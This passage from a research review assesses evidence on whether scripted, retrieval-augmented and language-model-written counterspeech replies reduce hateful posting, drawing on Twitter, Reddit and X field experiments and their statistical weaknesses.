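Human judges avoid these absurdities, but their judgments depend on what they look for. In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) labelled 4,214 replies for six qualities: clarity, evidence, emotional appeal, rebuttal, fairness, and how well the reply suited its audience. They then trained software to predict the labels. On replies similar to those it had learned from, the software averaged 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score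 fell to 0.66 when the software learned from the charities' replies and labelled those of Twitter users. Despite the paper's title, the labels describe how a reply is written, and the researchers leave its effect on readers to future work.

### Looking up facts first

A language model can write confidently about bus fares even when it has no information about them. To address this, retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. In the example, the search might find the bus company's inspection report, and the bot could then write: "Last year's ticket checks found that foreign students paid as often as everyone else."

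Earlier systems searched news articles, Wikipedia or the web. To reduce the risk of repeating misinformation, *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) used 32,792 documents from United Nations and European Union institutions, split into about 3.2 million passages. For each hateful message, a search program selected the three most similar passages, and a language model summarized each passage in two sentences. The model then used these summaries to write a reply of no more than two sentences. The researchers tested three search methods and four fairly small language models on 5,003 hateful messages from MultiCONAN, a successor to CONAN that covers several target groups. The best search method compared meaning, so it could find relevant passages that shared no words with the message.

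A language model acting as judge chose GPT-4o-mini's replies with retrieval over those without it in 4,223 of the 5,003 cases. This result is weaker than it appears because the judge's instructions stated that more well-chosen facts are better, which favours a system designed to add facts.

The human ratings are better evidence, though there are far fewer of them. Twenty-six volunteers each rated nine replies to ten hateful messages. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality rating from 1.89 to 2.41 on a three-point scale, and volunteers rated its replies effective 73% of the time, up from 57%. They rated the dataset's own replies, which people and a language model had produced together, effective only 18% of the time. Yet GPT-4o-mini scored slightly worse with retrieval than without it on BLEU and ROUGE, which used those same replies as the ideal answers.

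Volunteers who belonged to at least one of the groups under attack judged 68% of the replies with retrieval effective, compared with 71% for the other volunteers. Without retrieval, the figures were 43% and 53%. These comparisons are rough because volunteers counted as members of an attacked group even when they rated a reply about a different group, such as a woman rating a reply about migrants.

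Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the evidence answers the claim. In one of the paper's examples, the hateful message alleges that Jews control Hollywood. The reply with retrieval linked this to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a notorious antisemitic forgery, and then called for "a more nuanced understanding of the complex dynamics in the film industry". The history is useful, but it isn't evidence about who runs the studios, and the wording is too formal for most comment sections. The researchers also used software to compare GPT-4o-mini's replies with the retrieved passages. It found few contradictions, but the passages neither contradicted nor directly supported most of the content.

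Cost is a minor obstacle. With GPT-4o-mini, retrieval made the replies more than seven times as expensive, but all 5,003 cost only about $1.22 per search method. At that rate, a million replies would cost about $245, far less than the earlier estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Adding the conversation and the poster's history

Cima and colleagues tested whether replies improve when the model has more information about the commenter and the discussion. Their 128 comments came from five Reddit communities that discuss US politics. They used LLaMA2-13B, which Meta released in 2023 and which was already old when the paper came out in July 2026. In the basic prompt, they told the model to act as a Reddit moderator and write a brief, respectful response to a comment that "exhibits hate speech".

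The researchers could extend this prompt with up to two preceding messages, ten of the poster's earlier comments, or a summary of the poster's style and interests. They could also train the model further on MultiCONAN, on the Reddit data from 2019, or on ordinary comments and replies from the five communities to teach it their tone. They combined these options into 36 configurations, which produced 4,608 replies.

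There were too many configurations for people to rate, so the researchers ranked them with automatic measures and chose six. These were the best and worst from each of three groups: those that adapted replies to the community or conversation, those that personalized them to the poster, and those that did both. The researchers added the unmodified model as a baseline and selected 20 typical replies from each of the seven.

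The crowd study had 4,797 participants and was pre-registered (the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data). About half the participants saw only the comment and the reply, while the rest also saw the community's name, the previous message and a summary of the poster. They rated each reply's relevance, truthfulness and suitability as counterspeech. They also rated whether it seemed to come from an AI and how likely it was to bring the poster, or the wider conversation, back to civility.

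| Further training | Information added to the prompt | Ratings compared with the baseline | Replies without corrective language | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | – | 0% | 0% |
| None | Conversation | More likely to persuade the poster, among raters who saw the context | 0% | 0% |
| None | Conversation and past comments | More suitable and more likely to persuade the poster, among raters who did not see the context | 0% | 0% |
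| MultiCONAN and community replies | None | Worse | 80.5% | 13.3% |
| 2019 Reddit data | Past comments | Worse | 35.9% | 5.5% |
| MultiCONAN and 2019 Reddit data | Past comments | Worse | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| MultiCONAN and community replies | Conversation and past comments | Worse | 90.6% | 8.6% |

Adding the conversation to the prompt, with or without the poster's past comments, helped a little. Most of the other differences between these versions and the baseline were small enough to be due to chance. Summaries of the poster did poorly because, without further training, the model broke off more than half of its replies early. Human raters did not assess any configuration with summaries.

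All four versions with further training did worse than the baseline, although raters thought they sounded more human. The models in the third and last rows of the table received exactly the same information, and only the one with further training lost its corrective language, so the extra context was not the cause. That model had learned to join the conversation, and it answered a sarcastic remark about a political slogan with "I think it's more about the color than anything else." A toxicity filter would catch the worst of these replies but miss the pointless ones.

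However, the measure of corrective language is crude. A reply passes if it appeals to a norm, tells the poster what to do or opens with a command, so a plain factual rebuttal can fail. Some of the comments also needed no correction. One of the trained models was arguably right to tell a user who had sworn about politics that it didn't see "how your statement is hateful".

The versions that people preferred also had weaknesses. About 90% of the replies from models without further training contained at least one stock moderator's phrase. When one user wrote "Forgot about that idiot haha", the model, given the conversation as context, asked the user not to insult the residents of Saskatchewan.

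The automatic measures did not predict which versions people would like. Their ranking of the seven versions correlated at −0.43 with the ranking by raters who saw the context, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The two groups of raters produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.62, but individual raters agreed with one another barely more than chance. Averages over thousands of people can still reveal small differences between versions, but they are a poor guide to how any one person would take a particular reply.

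The researchers also scored a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on the automatic measures, with mixed results. People rated only the LLaMA2 replies, so it's unclear how much a current model would gain from the same context.

The participants rated persuasiveness by guessing how somebody else would react, and the people who wrote the 128 comments never received a reply, so the ratings do not measure changes in behaviour. Measuring those changes requires a field experiment, such as the one Bär and colleagues ran on X.

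## Did scripted replies reduce hateful posting?

Some scripted replies reduced hateful posting, usually by a small amount. Between 2015 and 2022, researchers ran four field studies of scripted replies, three on Twitter and one on Reddit. In each study, attacks fell or deletions rose after at least one kind of reply. Several other replies made no detectable difference, and nobody followed the recipients for more than about two months. The Reddit study used a bot that found and answered posts by itself, but it did not assign replies at random. The Twitter studies did, so they provide the best evidence, although people sent those replies by hand.

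### The same message from four kinds of sender

In the slur experiment, Munger kept the message the same and varied the sender. The 242 subjects were white men or users whose profiles did not reveal their identity. Those who got a reply received it within 24 hours of tweeting the slur at someone. The reply opened with "Hey man" and asked them to remember that their language hurt real people.

The accounts that sent the scripted reply had cartoon faces with identical features and clothes. Munger gave some of them dark skin and names that Americans associate with black men, and the others light skin and names associated with white men. He bought enough followers for some accounts to bring them to 500 to 550, and left the rest with ten or fewer. Each of the four resulting types of account replied to between 44 and 50 men, and a control group of 51 received no reply. Earlier research suggested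 that people take criticism better from members of their own group and from people with status, so Munger predicted that the white accounts with many followers would work best.

Replies from that account reduced the men's use of the slur. In the first week, they used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjusting for how often they had used it before. The difference shrank to 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. By two months it was no longer statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced the remaining difference. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the reply, an average of just under four each.

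The other three kinds of sender produced smaller falls, none of them statistically significant. These tests compared each sender with the control group, not with the other senders, so they don't show that only the white, popular account worked. With fewer than 50 men in each group, a modest effect of the other accounts could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some subjects deleted their accounts, made them private or were banned during the experiment. Munger counted them as sending no more slurs, which could have exaggerated the effect of the white, popular account, whose group had the most dropouts (18%, against 16% of the control group). But when he assumed that the missing subjects had carried on as before, the first-week fall barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.25.

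One type of reply in the experiment also backfired with some users. Munger expected replies to work better on men who showed their real name or face, because he thought anonymous users would be less invested in their online communities and so care less about group norms. Instead, they worked better on anonymous users. Among the 158 who were fully anonymous, replies from the white account with many followers reduced use of the slur by 0.34 uses a day in the first week. Among the 84 who gave a name or a picture, no sender reduced it, and those who got a reply from a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day than the control group.

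Munger attributes the rise to reactance, in which people resist a message because it feels like pressure and sometimes do more of what it discourages. About 30% of the recipients replied to the account that had rebuked them, and one man sent a black account two abusive tweets, each containing the slur. Munger suspects that reactance also hid some of the benefit in the first week, before the angriest recipients calmed down, but he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

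The rise is good evidence that a rebuke can make some people behave worse, but it doesn't reliably show how often that happens. The 84 men were split among five groups, with about 17 in each, so two or three furious people could account for much of the rise. People also choose how anonymous to be, and the men who used their real names may have differed from the others in ways that Munger did not measure.

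*The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate* (Cypris, 2024) reports a later Twitter experiment that again varied the ethnicity and follower count of accounts replying to a racial slur. Based on this experiment and others on a mock forum, Cypris concludes that counterspeech can reduce later hate speech by the people who receive it.

It is less clear whether Munger's approach would work on other kinds of abuse. He had planned a parallel experiment on misogynist harassment but dropped it because so many people used the relevant slurs affectionately with friends that one person could not tell harassment from banter. Any bot would have the same problem with far more posts.

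### The bot that ran by itself

Bilewicz and colleagues automated that sorting. Their bot worked in r/MensRights, where mostly male users discuss men's rights and alleged discrimination by women, and in r/TooAfraidToAsk, a forum for awkward questions. It replied to personal attacks of any kind, a broader category than hate speech. For each user, the researchers compared the share of comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before the reply with the share in the 60 days after it. For users in the control group, they compared the 60 days before and after a random moment.

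The bot sent three types of message. A disapproval message sympathized with the user's feelings but objected to the wording. A norm message praised respectful discussion in general terms, for example by calling it "a wonderful sign of character". An empathy message reminded the user that there are "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the ...".

| Message | Users | Attacks before, as a share of comments | Attacks after |
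|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norm | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

These falls of between a fifth and a third are large in relative terms but modest in absolute terms. Someone who wrote one comment a day would have reduced their attacks by less than half an attack, on average, over the 60 days. The differences between the three messages were small enough to be due to chance.

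The comparison with users from other forums is the weak point. Moderators in r/MensRights or r/TooAfraidToAsk might have become stricter during those months, or a long-running quarrel might have ended. Either change could look like an effect of the bot.

The treated users also started with higher attack rates than the controls. People who behave unusually badly at one moment tend to drift back towards their own average whether or not anyone replies to them, an effect called regression to the mean. A bot that responds to attacks will often reply to people at such moments. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the control users also had to have made at least one attack in the earlier period, yet their rate did not fall. In addition, the treated group that started closest to the controls, at 2.1%, improved the most.

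A more serious problem is that the researchers kept only users who commented at least as much after the reply as before it. If the bot annoyed some of the most aggressive users into leaving Reddit, or embarrassed them into posting less, the results would miss these important effects. The researchers applied the same rule to the control group, but that doesn't solve the problem, because nobody in that group had received a reply that might make them go quiet.

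Finally, four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company that built the bot. The paper describes only one detector, the company's own, used both to decide whom to answer and to count attacks. A user who switched from plain insults to sneering that the software missed would seem to have improved. None of this means that the researchers did anything wrong, but the finding would be much more convincing if an independent team reproduced it with its own way of counting attacks.

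*AI Policy and Practice*, a slide presentation by Tempska, one of the company's authors, gives figures for r/MensRights as a whole. Attacks made up 0.90% of comments from January to March 2019, before the bot began, and 0.73% from June to September. These figures cover everyone who commented, so they avoid the problem of excluded users, but on their own they cannot separate the bot's effect from other changes between winter and summer. Bilewicz and colleagues report that a comparison with similar forums also supports their result.

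### Appeals to empathy

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, reversed Munger's design by keeping the senders as neutral as possible and varying the message. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they found English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic and religious minorities, and randomly assigned the people who posted them to receive one of three replies or no reply.

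- The empathy reply described the effect on the people under attack. One version told the sender that it "really hurts" African Americans to see such language.
- The warning pointed out that the sender's friends and family could see the tweet too.
- The humorous reply was a picture of an animal getting in the way of something, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

The final sample had 1,350 users, 538 of them in the control group. Another 230 accounts had gone private or been suspended, but they made up a similar share of every group, so losing them probably did not distort the comparison.

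Over the next four weeks, people assigned to the empathy reply sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average than the control group. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. The warnings and the animal pictures had no consistent effect on anything the researchers measured.

Even the empathy results are fragile. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The study tested three messages on six outcomes, and about one in 18 such tests would be significant by chance alone. After correction for the number of outcomes, the figures for the empathy reply were 5.3% for deletions and 11.2% for the number of xenophobic tweets, so neither result was significant. A test of several outcomes together was significant for empathy (1.7%) but clearly not for the other two messages. The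 empathy reply probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the reply made people less hateful. Those who received it sent 91.6 fewer tweets in total over the four weeks, which means about 70 fewer other tweets for each xenophobic tweet that went unsent. The share of their tweets that were xenophobic, which was the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, did not change significantly. A stranger's reproach may have made people tweet less about every subject for a while. The researchers recommend that future studies look for such "chilling" effects.

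A year later, several members of the same team ran a larger experiment, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). It covered 2,102 xenophobic tweets, mostly by users in the United States, and compared four kinds of reply with no reply. The first asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked. The second asked the sender to compare it with their own experience: "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." In the third, the account mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who had received tweets like this and found that "they hurt every time". The fourth only expressed disapproval, so that the researchers could test whether taking someone else's perspective had any additional effect.

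The three perspective replies increased deletions. Of the people who received one of them, 8.7% deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% of the control group. That is about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, and the difference remained significant after correction. Of those who received the disapproval message, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly different from the control group. The reply that asked for an analogy did slightly better than the other two perspective replies, but the difference could be due to chance.

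The replies had no clear effect on later posting. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's tweets over the following four weeks, and 0.3% of tweets from people who had received either a perspective reply or the disapproval message. Such tweets were so rare that this difference could be due to chance. The original tweets also drew fewer likes after a perspective reply, averaging 0.91 against 1.98 in the control group. That difference was no longer significant after correction, and deletions account for part of it, because the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes. The clearest effect of the perspective replies was that some people deleted a tweet they had already posted.

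Few of the senders admitted to a change of heart. The researchers classified 418 answers that senders wrote to the replies: 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the prejudice or attacked the account. Cypris cites a similar pattern in a study of anti-Roma hate on Facebook, where people who received counterspeech were twenty times more likely to continue than to admit they had done wrong. Deletions still rose, so public reactions can be a misleading measure. An operator who judged a campaign by the answers it received would probably call it a failure.

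In both experiments, people rather than an automated bot read the candidate tweets, decided which were hateful, and sent the replies from six accounts they controlled. Like Munger's accounts and the Reddit bot, these accounts posed as ordinary users.

### How large were the effects?

| Study | Who sent the replies | Sample | Message | Main result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | The researcher, by hand | 242 Twitter users, assigned at random | Reminder that slurs hurt real people | 0.11 fewer slurs a day over a month, from the white account with many followers | Two months, by which time the effect was not significant |
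| Bilewicz and colleagues | Software | 891 Reddit users, with controls from other forums | Disapproval, general norm or empathy | Attacks fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points | 60 days |
| Hangartner and colleagues | People, from six accounts | 1,350 Twitter users, assigned at random | Empathy, warning or humor | Empathy raised deletions by 8.4 percentage points; nothing consistent for the others | Four weeks |
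| Gennaro and colleagues | People, from six accounts | 2,102 Twitter users, assigned at random | Three kinds of perspective-taking, or disapproval | Perspective replies raised deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%; no clear change in later posting | Four weeks |

The effects in this table are probably overestimates. In a small experiment, an effect has to look large to stand out from the random variation between people, so the effects that reach significance tend to be too high. The two empathy experiments may be an example. Gennaro and colleagues included the kind of message that had worked in the first experiment in the second one too. When they put both results on a common scale, its effect on deletions was a little over half as large in the second.

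A much bigger trial gives some idea of what to expect from replies, although it tested advertisements. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had written, shared or liked posts attacking the country's ethnic groups. For 20 weeks, X showed some of them a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behavior. Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to see the video. More than half of that group never saw it, and the researchers estimate a fall of 5.5% among those who did. About three-quarters of the effect remained in the four months after the campaign.

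A personal reply might have a larger effect than an advertisement, since it concerns something the recipient has just written. But if the true effect of a reply is closer to 5% than to 30%, experiments with a few hundred people in each group will usually miss it. That possibility is a reason to doubt the large falls on Reddit. It is also a reason not to dismiss humor and warnings as useless after one experiment, with fewer than 300 people in each group, found no consistent effect.

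As in the smaller studies, there was no sign in the Nigerian trial that hateful posting fell faster than ordinary posting. Users assigned to the videos posted 4.6% less overall. This makes the exclusion rule in the Reddit study a more serious problem, because if people typically respond to a reproach by posting less, Bilewicz and colleagues excluded many of the people the reproaches affected.

Jahani and colleagues also found a significant fall in hate posts only among users whose share of hateful posts had been relatively small. For the more hateful half, the change could have been due to chance. A counterspeech bot that targeted the most hateful users might therefore be replying to the people it is least likely to influence.

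The evidence is also mixed on whether empathy is the best approach. It beat humor and warnings in one experiment, but on Reddit the empathy message was followed by the smallest fall of the three. In the experiment with four replies, disapproval and perspective-taking were followed by the same low share of xenophobic tweets. Bär and colleagues later tested empathy against warnings and failed to reproduce its advantage.

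### What happened when people replied on their own

People who answer hate online usually choose their words less carefully than experimenters do. To study the effect of these ordinary replies, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, examined 25 hateful Reddit forums, or subreddits. The project, based largely at the University of Southern California, focused on newcomers, who are more likely to leave than established members. The researchers looked at each newcomer's first comment and checked whether the person ever posted in another thread after receiving a reply.

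They paired each newcomer who had received a reply with a similar one who had not, matching them on account age, the comment's position in the thread, its length, and how positive or negative its wording was. They then divided the share of answered newcomers who came back by the share of unanswered newcomers who did. A ratio of 1 means that replies made no difference.

Newcomers who received polite counterspeech were about as likely to return as those who received no reply, a ratio of about 1. For counterspeech that attacked the newcomer, the ratio was 0.88. If 50 in every 100 unanswered newcomers came back, 44 in every 100 would come back after a hostile reply. Those who left the forum did not leave Reddit, and the researchers could not see whether any of them took their views to a more extreme site. In the university's own account of the research, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering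 Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), team member Keith Burghardt says that polite counterspeech "isn't doing enough". He does not recommend the hostile kind, because it adds to the general hostility and could start flame wars.

The finding about polite replies is less certain than it sounds. The researchers identified counterspeech with software whose precision was only 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the replies it flagged were probably something else. Those mislabeled replies could have hidden a real effect of polite counterspeech. A stricter detector gave similar results, but its precision was only 0.50. The researchers write that the detector needs more work.

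The basic problem is that nobody assigned the replies at random, which better software would not fix. Two newcomers with accounts of the same age might each write a 20-word comment of equally negative tone, though one wants to make friends and the other plans to provoke people for an evening and not return. The provocateur is more likely both to get an angry reply and to leave, so angry replies will seem to drive people away even if they have no effect. Matching removes only measured differences, and these researchers did not measure why people joined. The bias could also run the other way if people save their patient replies for newcomers who seem thoughtful and would have stayed to talk anyway.

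The same caution applies to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years from 2015. The replies followed by the least hate were plain statements of opinion without insults, even when they contained no facts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Reddit result, because the two projects measured different things. An insult could drive one newcomer out of a forum and still make the rest of the conversation nastier. The German pattern may also arise because people are more inclined to offer a calm opinion in discussions that are already calming down.

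Random assignment avoids this problem because it is unrelated to why a person joined or how a discussion is going. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to arrange for polite replies, but testing hostile ones would require researchers to insult strangers on purpose, which an ethics board seems very unlikely to approve.

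## Do replies written by language models work better, or do they backfire?

There is no good evidence yet that replies written by language models reduce hateful posting, and only weak evidence that they increase it. Most of what researchers know comes from an experiment that Bär and colleagues at LMU Munich ran on X in the summer of 2024. They concluded that such replies are ineffective and may backfire. But much of the evidence for backfiring shows only that the model's replies did worse than scripted ones, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

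### The Munich experiment

Between June 7 and July 26, 2024, the researchers searched X for slurs and other keywords, reviewed the results by hand and picked out users who had written a hateful post. They left out retweets, replies, likely bots and people who had posted fewer than five times in the past week. They randomly assigned 2,778 users to five groups. Of these, 99 dropped out because they changed their privacy settings or X suspended them, and 15 withdrew when the researchers told them about the study afterwards, which left 2,664.

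One group received no reply. Everyone else received one public reply, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Each reply was either scripted or written by Llama 3 for that post. The replies came from accounts with unisex English names that also posted about sunsets and shared material from NASA and ESPN.

There were five scripts of each type. One empathy script read, in part, "Imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love", and one warning read, in part, "employers, family members, and friends may see what you post online". Llama 3 was given the post and told to work out why it was harmful before writing two or three short sentences. When someone had written an obscenity about Islam, it replied that such speech "can lead to discrimination and violence against Muslims" and could damage the poster's reputation.

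The table shows what happened over the next two weeks, before any statistical adjustment.

| Reply | Deleted the original post | Later hateful posts per user | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Scripted empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Model-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Scripted warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

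The paper's text and figures don't match on deletions. According to the text, every kind of reply except the model-written warning led to fewer deletions than no reply, but in the figures the exception is the scripted warning. The text also calls the adjusted effect of scripted warnings on deletions positive, but gives it as −0.83 percentage points. That effect was far from significant, so the figures don't support the paper's suggestion that scripted warnings encouraged people to delete their posts.

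The toxicity column needs care for a different reason. It shows relative changes, so a user whose average score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as a 100% increase, and a few usually mild users who post more toxic messages for two weeks can move the average a lot. When the researchers adjusted for differences that existed before the replies, including follower counts, earlier hateful posts and earlier toxicity, the gap between the two empathy groups shrank from 6.75 percentage points to 2.80.

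### Worse than no reply, or worse than a script?

After these adjustments, four differences were statistically significant: their p-values, the probabilities that researchers compare with the usual 5% threshold, were below 0.05.

| Reply and outcome | Compared with | Difference | p-value | Worse than no reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted warning, later hateful posts | No reply | 1.03 fewer per user | 0.022 | No, better |
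| Model-written empathy, deletions | No reply | 2.89 percentage points lower | 0.0345 | Yes |
| Model-written warning, later hateful posts | Scripted warning | 0.84 more per user | 0.032 | No significant difference |
| Model-written empathy, toxicity | Scripted empathy | 2.80 percentage points higher | 0.048 | No significant difference |

Only the result for deletions is a backfire, and it is poor evidence against language models in particular because the scripted empathy replies had almost the same effect. The scripted replies lowered the deletion rate by 2.62 percentage points compared with no reply (p = 0.055), and a direct comparison found no significant difference between scripted and model-written empathy replies. If the groups were equal in size, about 38 people deleted their posts in the control group and about 20 in each empathy group. Some recipients may have left their posts up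 to defend them, but the experiment didn't test this.

People who received a model-written warning went on to write about as many hateful posts as people who received nothing, and slightly fewer after adjustment. The scripted warnings seem to have helped, so the model-written ones look bad by comparison. That would be a reason to choose the script, which is also cheaper, but it doesn't show that the model's warnings did any harm.

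Later papers sometimes omit this distinction. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* summarizes the experiment as finding that contextualized replies "could backfire by increasing toxicity", but neither kind of model-written reply had a statistically significant effect on toxicity compared with no reply.

### Eighteen tests

The researchers compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, which makes 12 tests. They also compared model-written with scripted replies on the same outcomes, once for empathy and once for warnings, which adds six more. If none of the replies had any effect and the 18 tests were independent, there would still be about a 60% chance of at least one significant result.

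Chance would usually produce fewer than four significant results in 18 independent tests, but these tests were not independent, and the four results are closer to two pieces of evidence. Both results for warnings depend on the group that received scripted warnings. If that group happened to contain more people who were about to calm down anyway, it would look better than both the control group and the group that received model-written warnings. Both results for empathy also depend on a single group, the one that received model-written empathy.

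Bär and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering outcomes afterwards but doesn't reduce the number of chances for a false positive. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, 18, which gives about 0.003. The smallest p-value in the experiment, 0.022, is about eight times that. Even a lenient correction that counts only the three outcomes within each comparison raises the smallest p-value to 0.066, so none of the four results remains significant.

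By contrast, the rise in deletions after perspective replies in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* remained statistically significant after correction (p = 0.003 before, p = 0.012 after).

The scripted warnings may still have reduced hateful posts, even though the result did not survive correction for multiple tests. Without that correction, the reported p-value suggests that the warnings could plausibly have prevented anywhere from 0.15 to 1.9 hateful posts per user, which is a wide range.

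The experiment could also have missed useful effects, because the researchers divided their sample among five groups and users differed greatly in how much hate they posted. The researchers doubt that it did, because their sample was larger than those of earlier experiments. But a fall of 5.5%, the effect that Jahani and colleagues estimated for their celebrity videos, would be half a hateful post per user here, and the experiment would have detected it only about one time in five.

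An additional analysis compared subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, with non-subscribers. After model-written empathy, subscribers shared more hateful posts (p = 0.012) and showed higher toxicity (p = 0.024). Their toxicity was also higher after scripted empathy (p = 0.049). The analysis repeated the whole set of tests, so a few results like these are weak evidence. In the same analysis, the difference between model-written and scripted warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107). That figure probably applies only to non-subscribers, a smaller group than the full sample, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that the result is fragile.

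### Why might a tailored reply do worse?

If the model's replies really did do worse than the scripts, Bär and colleagues suggest that recipients may have recognized the text as artificial and felt deceived. They cite research in which people were more likely to identify tailored messages as machine-written, and other studies in which people reacted badly to empathy from a machine. Obermaier and colleagues also warn that AI-generated counterspeech can seem impersonal, manipulative or inauthentic.

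This is plausible, but the Munich researchers did not measure whether recipients suspected that a machine wrote the replies. The scripts hardly sounded spontaneous either. One ended, "Together, we can build a kinder world. Let's lead by example." If a canned tone were enough to make people more hostile, the scripts should have had that effect too.

The difference may instead come from the content of the replies. The scripted warnings were mostly about the poster's own interests and never explained what was wrong with the particular post. The model was instructed to explain the harm as well as give a warning, so its replies combined moral criticism with a threat. Some people may accept a general reminder that employers read social media but resent a stranger explaining their prejudice to them. The model could also exaggerate the threat, as when it mentioned "potential legal repercussions"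 to a user who had called a well-known investor a parasite.

A person following the same instructions might have produced the same result. The experiment had no group that received tailored replies written by people, so it cannot separate the effect of using a language model from that of criticizing the particular post.

Another possibility is that one unsolicited message is too little to change anyone. Bär and colleagues point out that some successful experiments on persuasion by AI involved long discussions. This could explain why most of the replies achieved little, but not why the model's replies did worse than the scripted ones, since everyone received only one message.

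Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried conversations instead. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently had a toxic comment removed to chat privately with a bot. The bot ran on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. About 12% of those invited agreed, for a total of 893 unpaid participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that received no messages from the bot.

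The first bots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some of the bots then told stories or cited the community's rules. Many participants found them condescending, and 29% of the conversations included hostility. In a second wave, the bots were more casual and opened with a broader question, such as whether the person had done anything online they were not proud of. Hostility fell to 11% of conversations, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. One participant called the experience "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

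Over four weeks, no version of the bot significantly changed how toxic people's later comments were, how much they posted, or whether moderators removed another of their comments. People whose earlier comments were the most toxic were more likely to be hostile to the bot, so those who reflected most may have had little bad behaviour to change.

The Reddit result makes it harder to explain the Munich result only by deception or the lack of a conversation, because the Reddit participants had knowingly agreed to talk to a bot. Still, the conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the groups were small enough that a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The researchers found no significant sign of harm.

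### Why did empathy do better in 2021 and warnings in 2024?

The Munich results are almost the reverse of what Hangartner and colleagues reported in 2021, when empathy seemed to help and warnings did not. Bär and colleagues based their scripts on the 2021 scripts, but the messages differed in ways that might matter.

The earlier empathy message named the people under attack and said that the tweet hurt them. The 2024 scripts mostly made general appeals for kindness, such as "spread messages of hope and inclusion, not fear". But the warnings became stronger. The earlier one mentioned that friends and family could see the tweet, and the later ones added job prospects and legal trouble. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3's empathy replies often named the group and were no better at prompting deletions.

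The posts differed too. The earlier experiment concentrated on attacks on immigrants and ethnic and religious minorities. The Munich keywords also included "nazi" and "parasite", and one of the posts the researchers answered was "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI". Llama 3 replied that this was disrespectful to "the millions of people who suffered under the real Nazi regime". An appeal to empathy for a vulnerable group is less relevant when the target is a president.

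The platform had also changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and Bär and colleagues cite reports that it became more hostile afterwards, so people may face fewer repercussions for what they post. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, describe a wider retreat by large platforms from policing content, most visibly at X. If users see more hate and less disapproval, an appeal to their better nature may become less effective, while a warning about their employer, who is outside the platform, may not. This explanation fits the results, but it was made after the fact. It also cannot explain why scripted and model-written replies had different results in 2024, because the researchers sent both on the same platform during the same weeks.

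Chance probably explains part of the reversal. After correction, neither individual empathy effect in the 2021 paper was significant, nor was the benefit of warnings in 2024. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference in deletions. The perspective replies that Gennaro and colleagues tested, which resemble appeals to empathy, raised deletions by 3.6 percentage points. The margins of error for both empathy replies in the Munich experiment rule out a rise that large, so those replies very likely failed to repeat the earlier success, even if they did no harm. Finding out why would take an experiment that varies the wording, the type of post and the platform separately, and none has done so.

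### How much evidence is there about behaviour?

*Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 45 studies of AI counterspeech against hate and names only three that tested replies in real-world settings: the Munich experiment, the Reddit bot of Bilewicz and colleagues, and the Polish experiment of Podolak and colleagues. The Reddit bot used scripts, and the Polish team measured engagement with the hateful tweets instead of what the people who posted them wrote later. That leaves the Munich experiment as the only field test in the review of how model-written replies affect the people who receive them.

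The review also misreports that test. Cosola and colleagues say in one passage that Bär and colleagues attributed the backfire to recipients feeling deceived because the AI was not disclosed, but in another that revealing the AI's involvement caused the backfire. Bär and colleagues suggested deception as a possible explanation but never compared disclosed with undisclosed replies.

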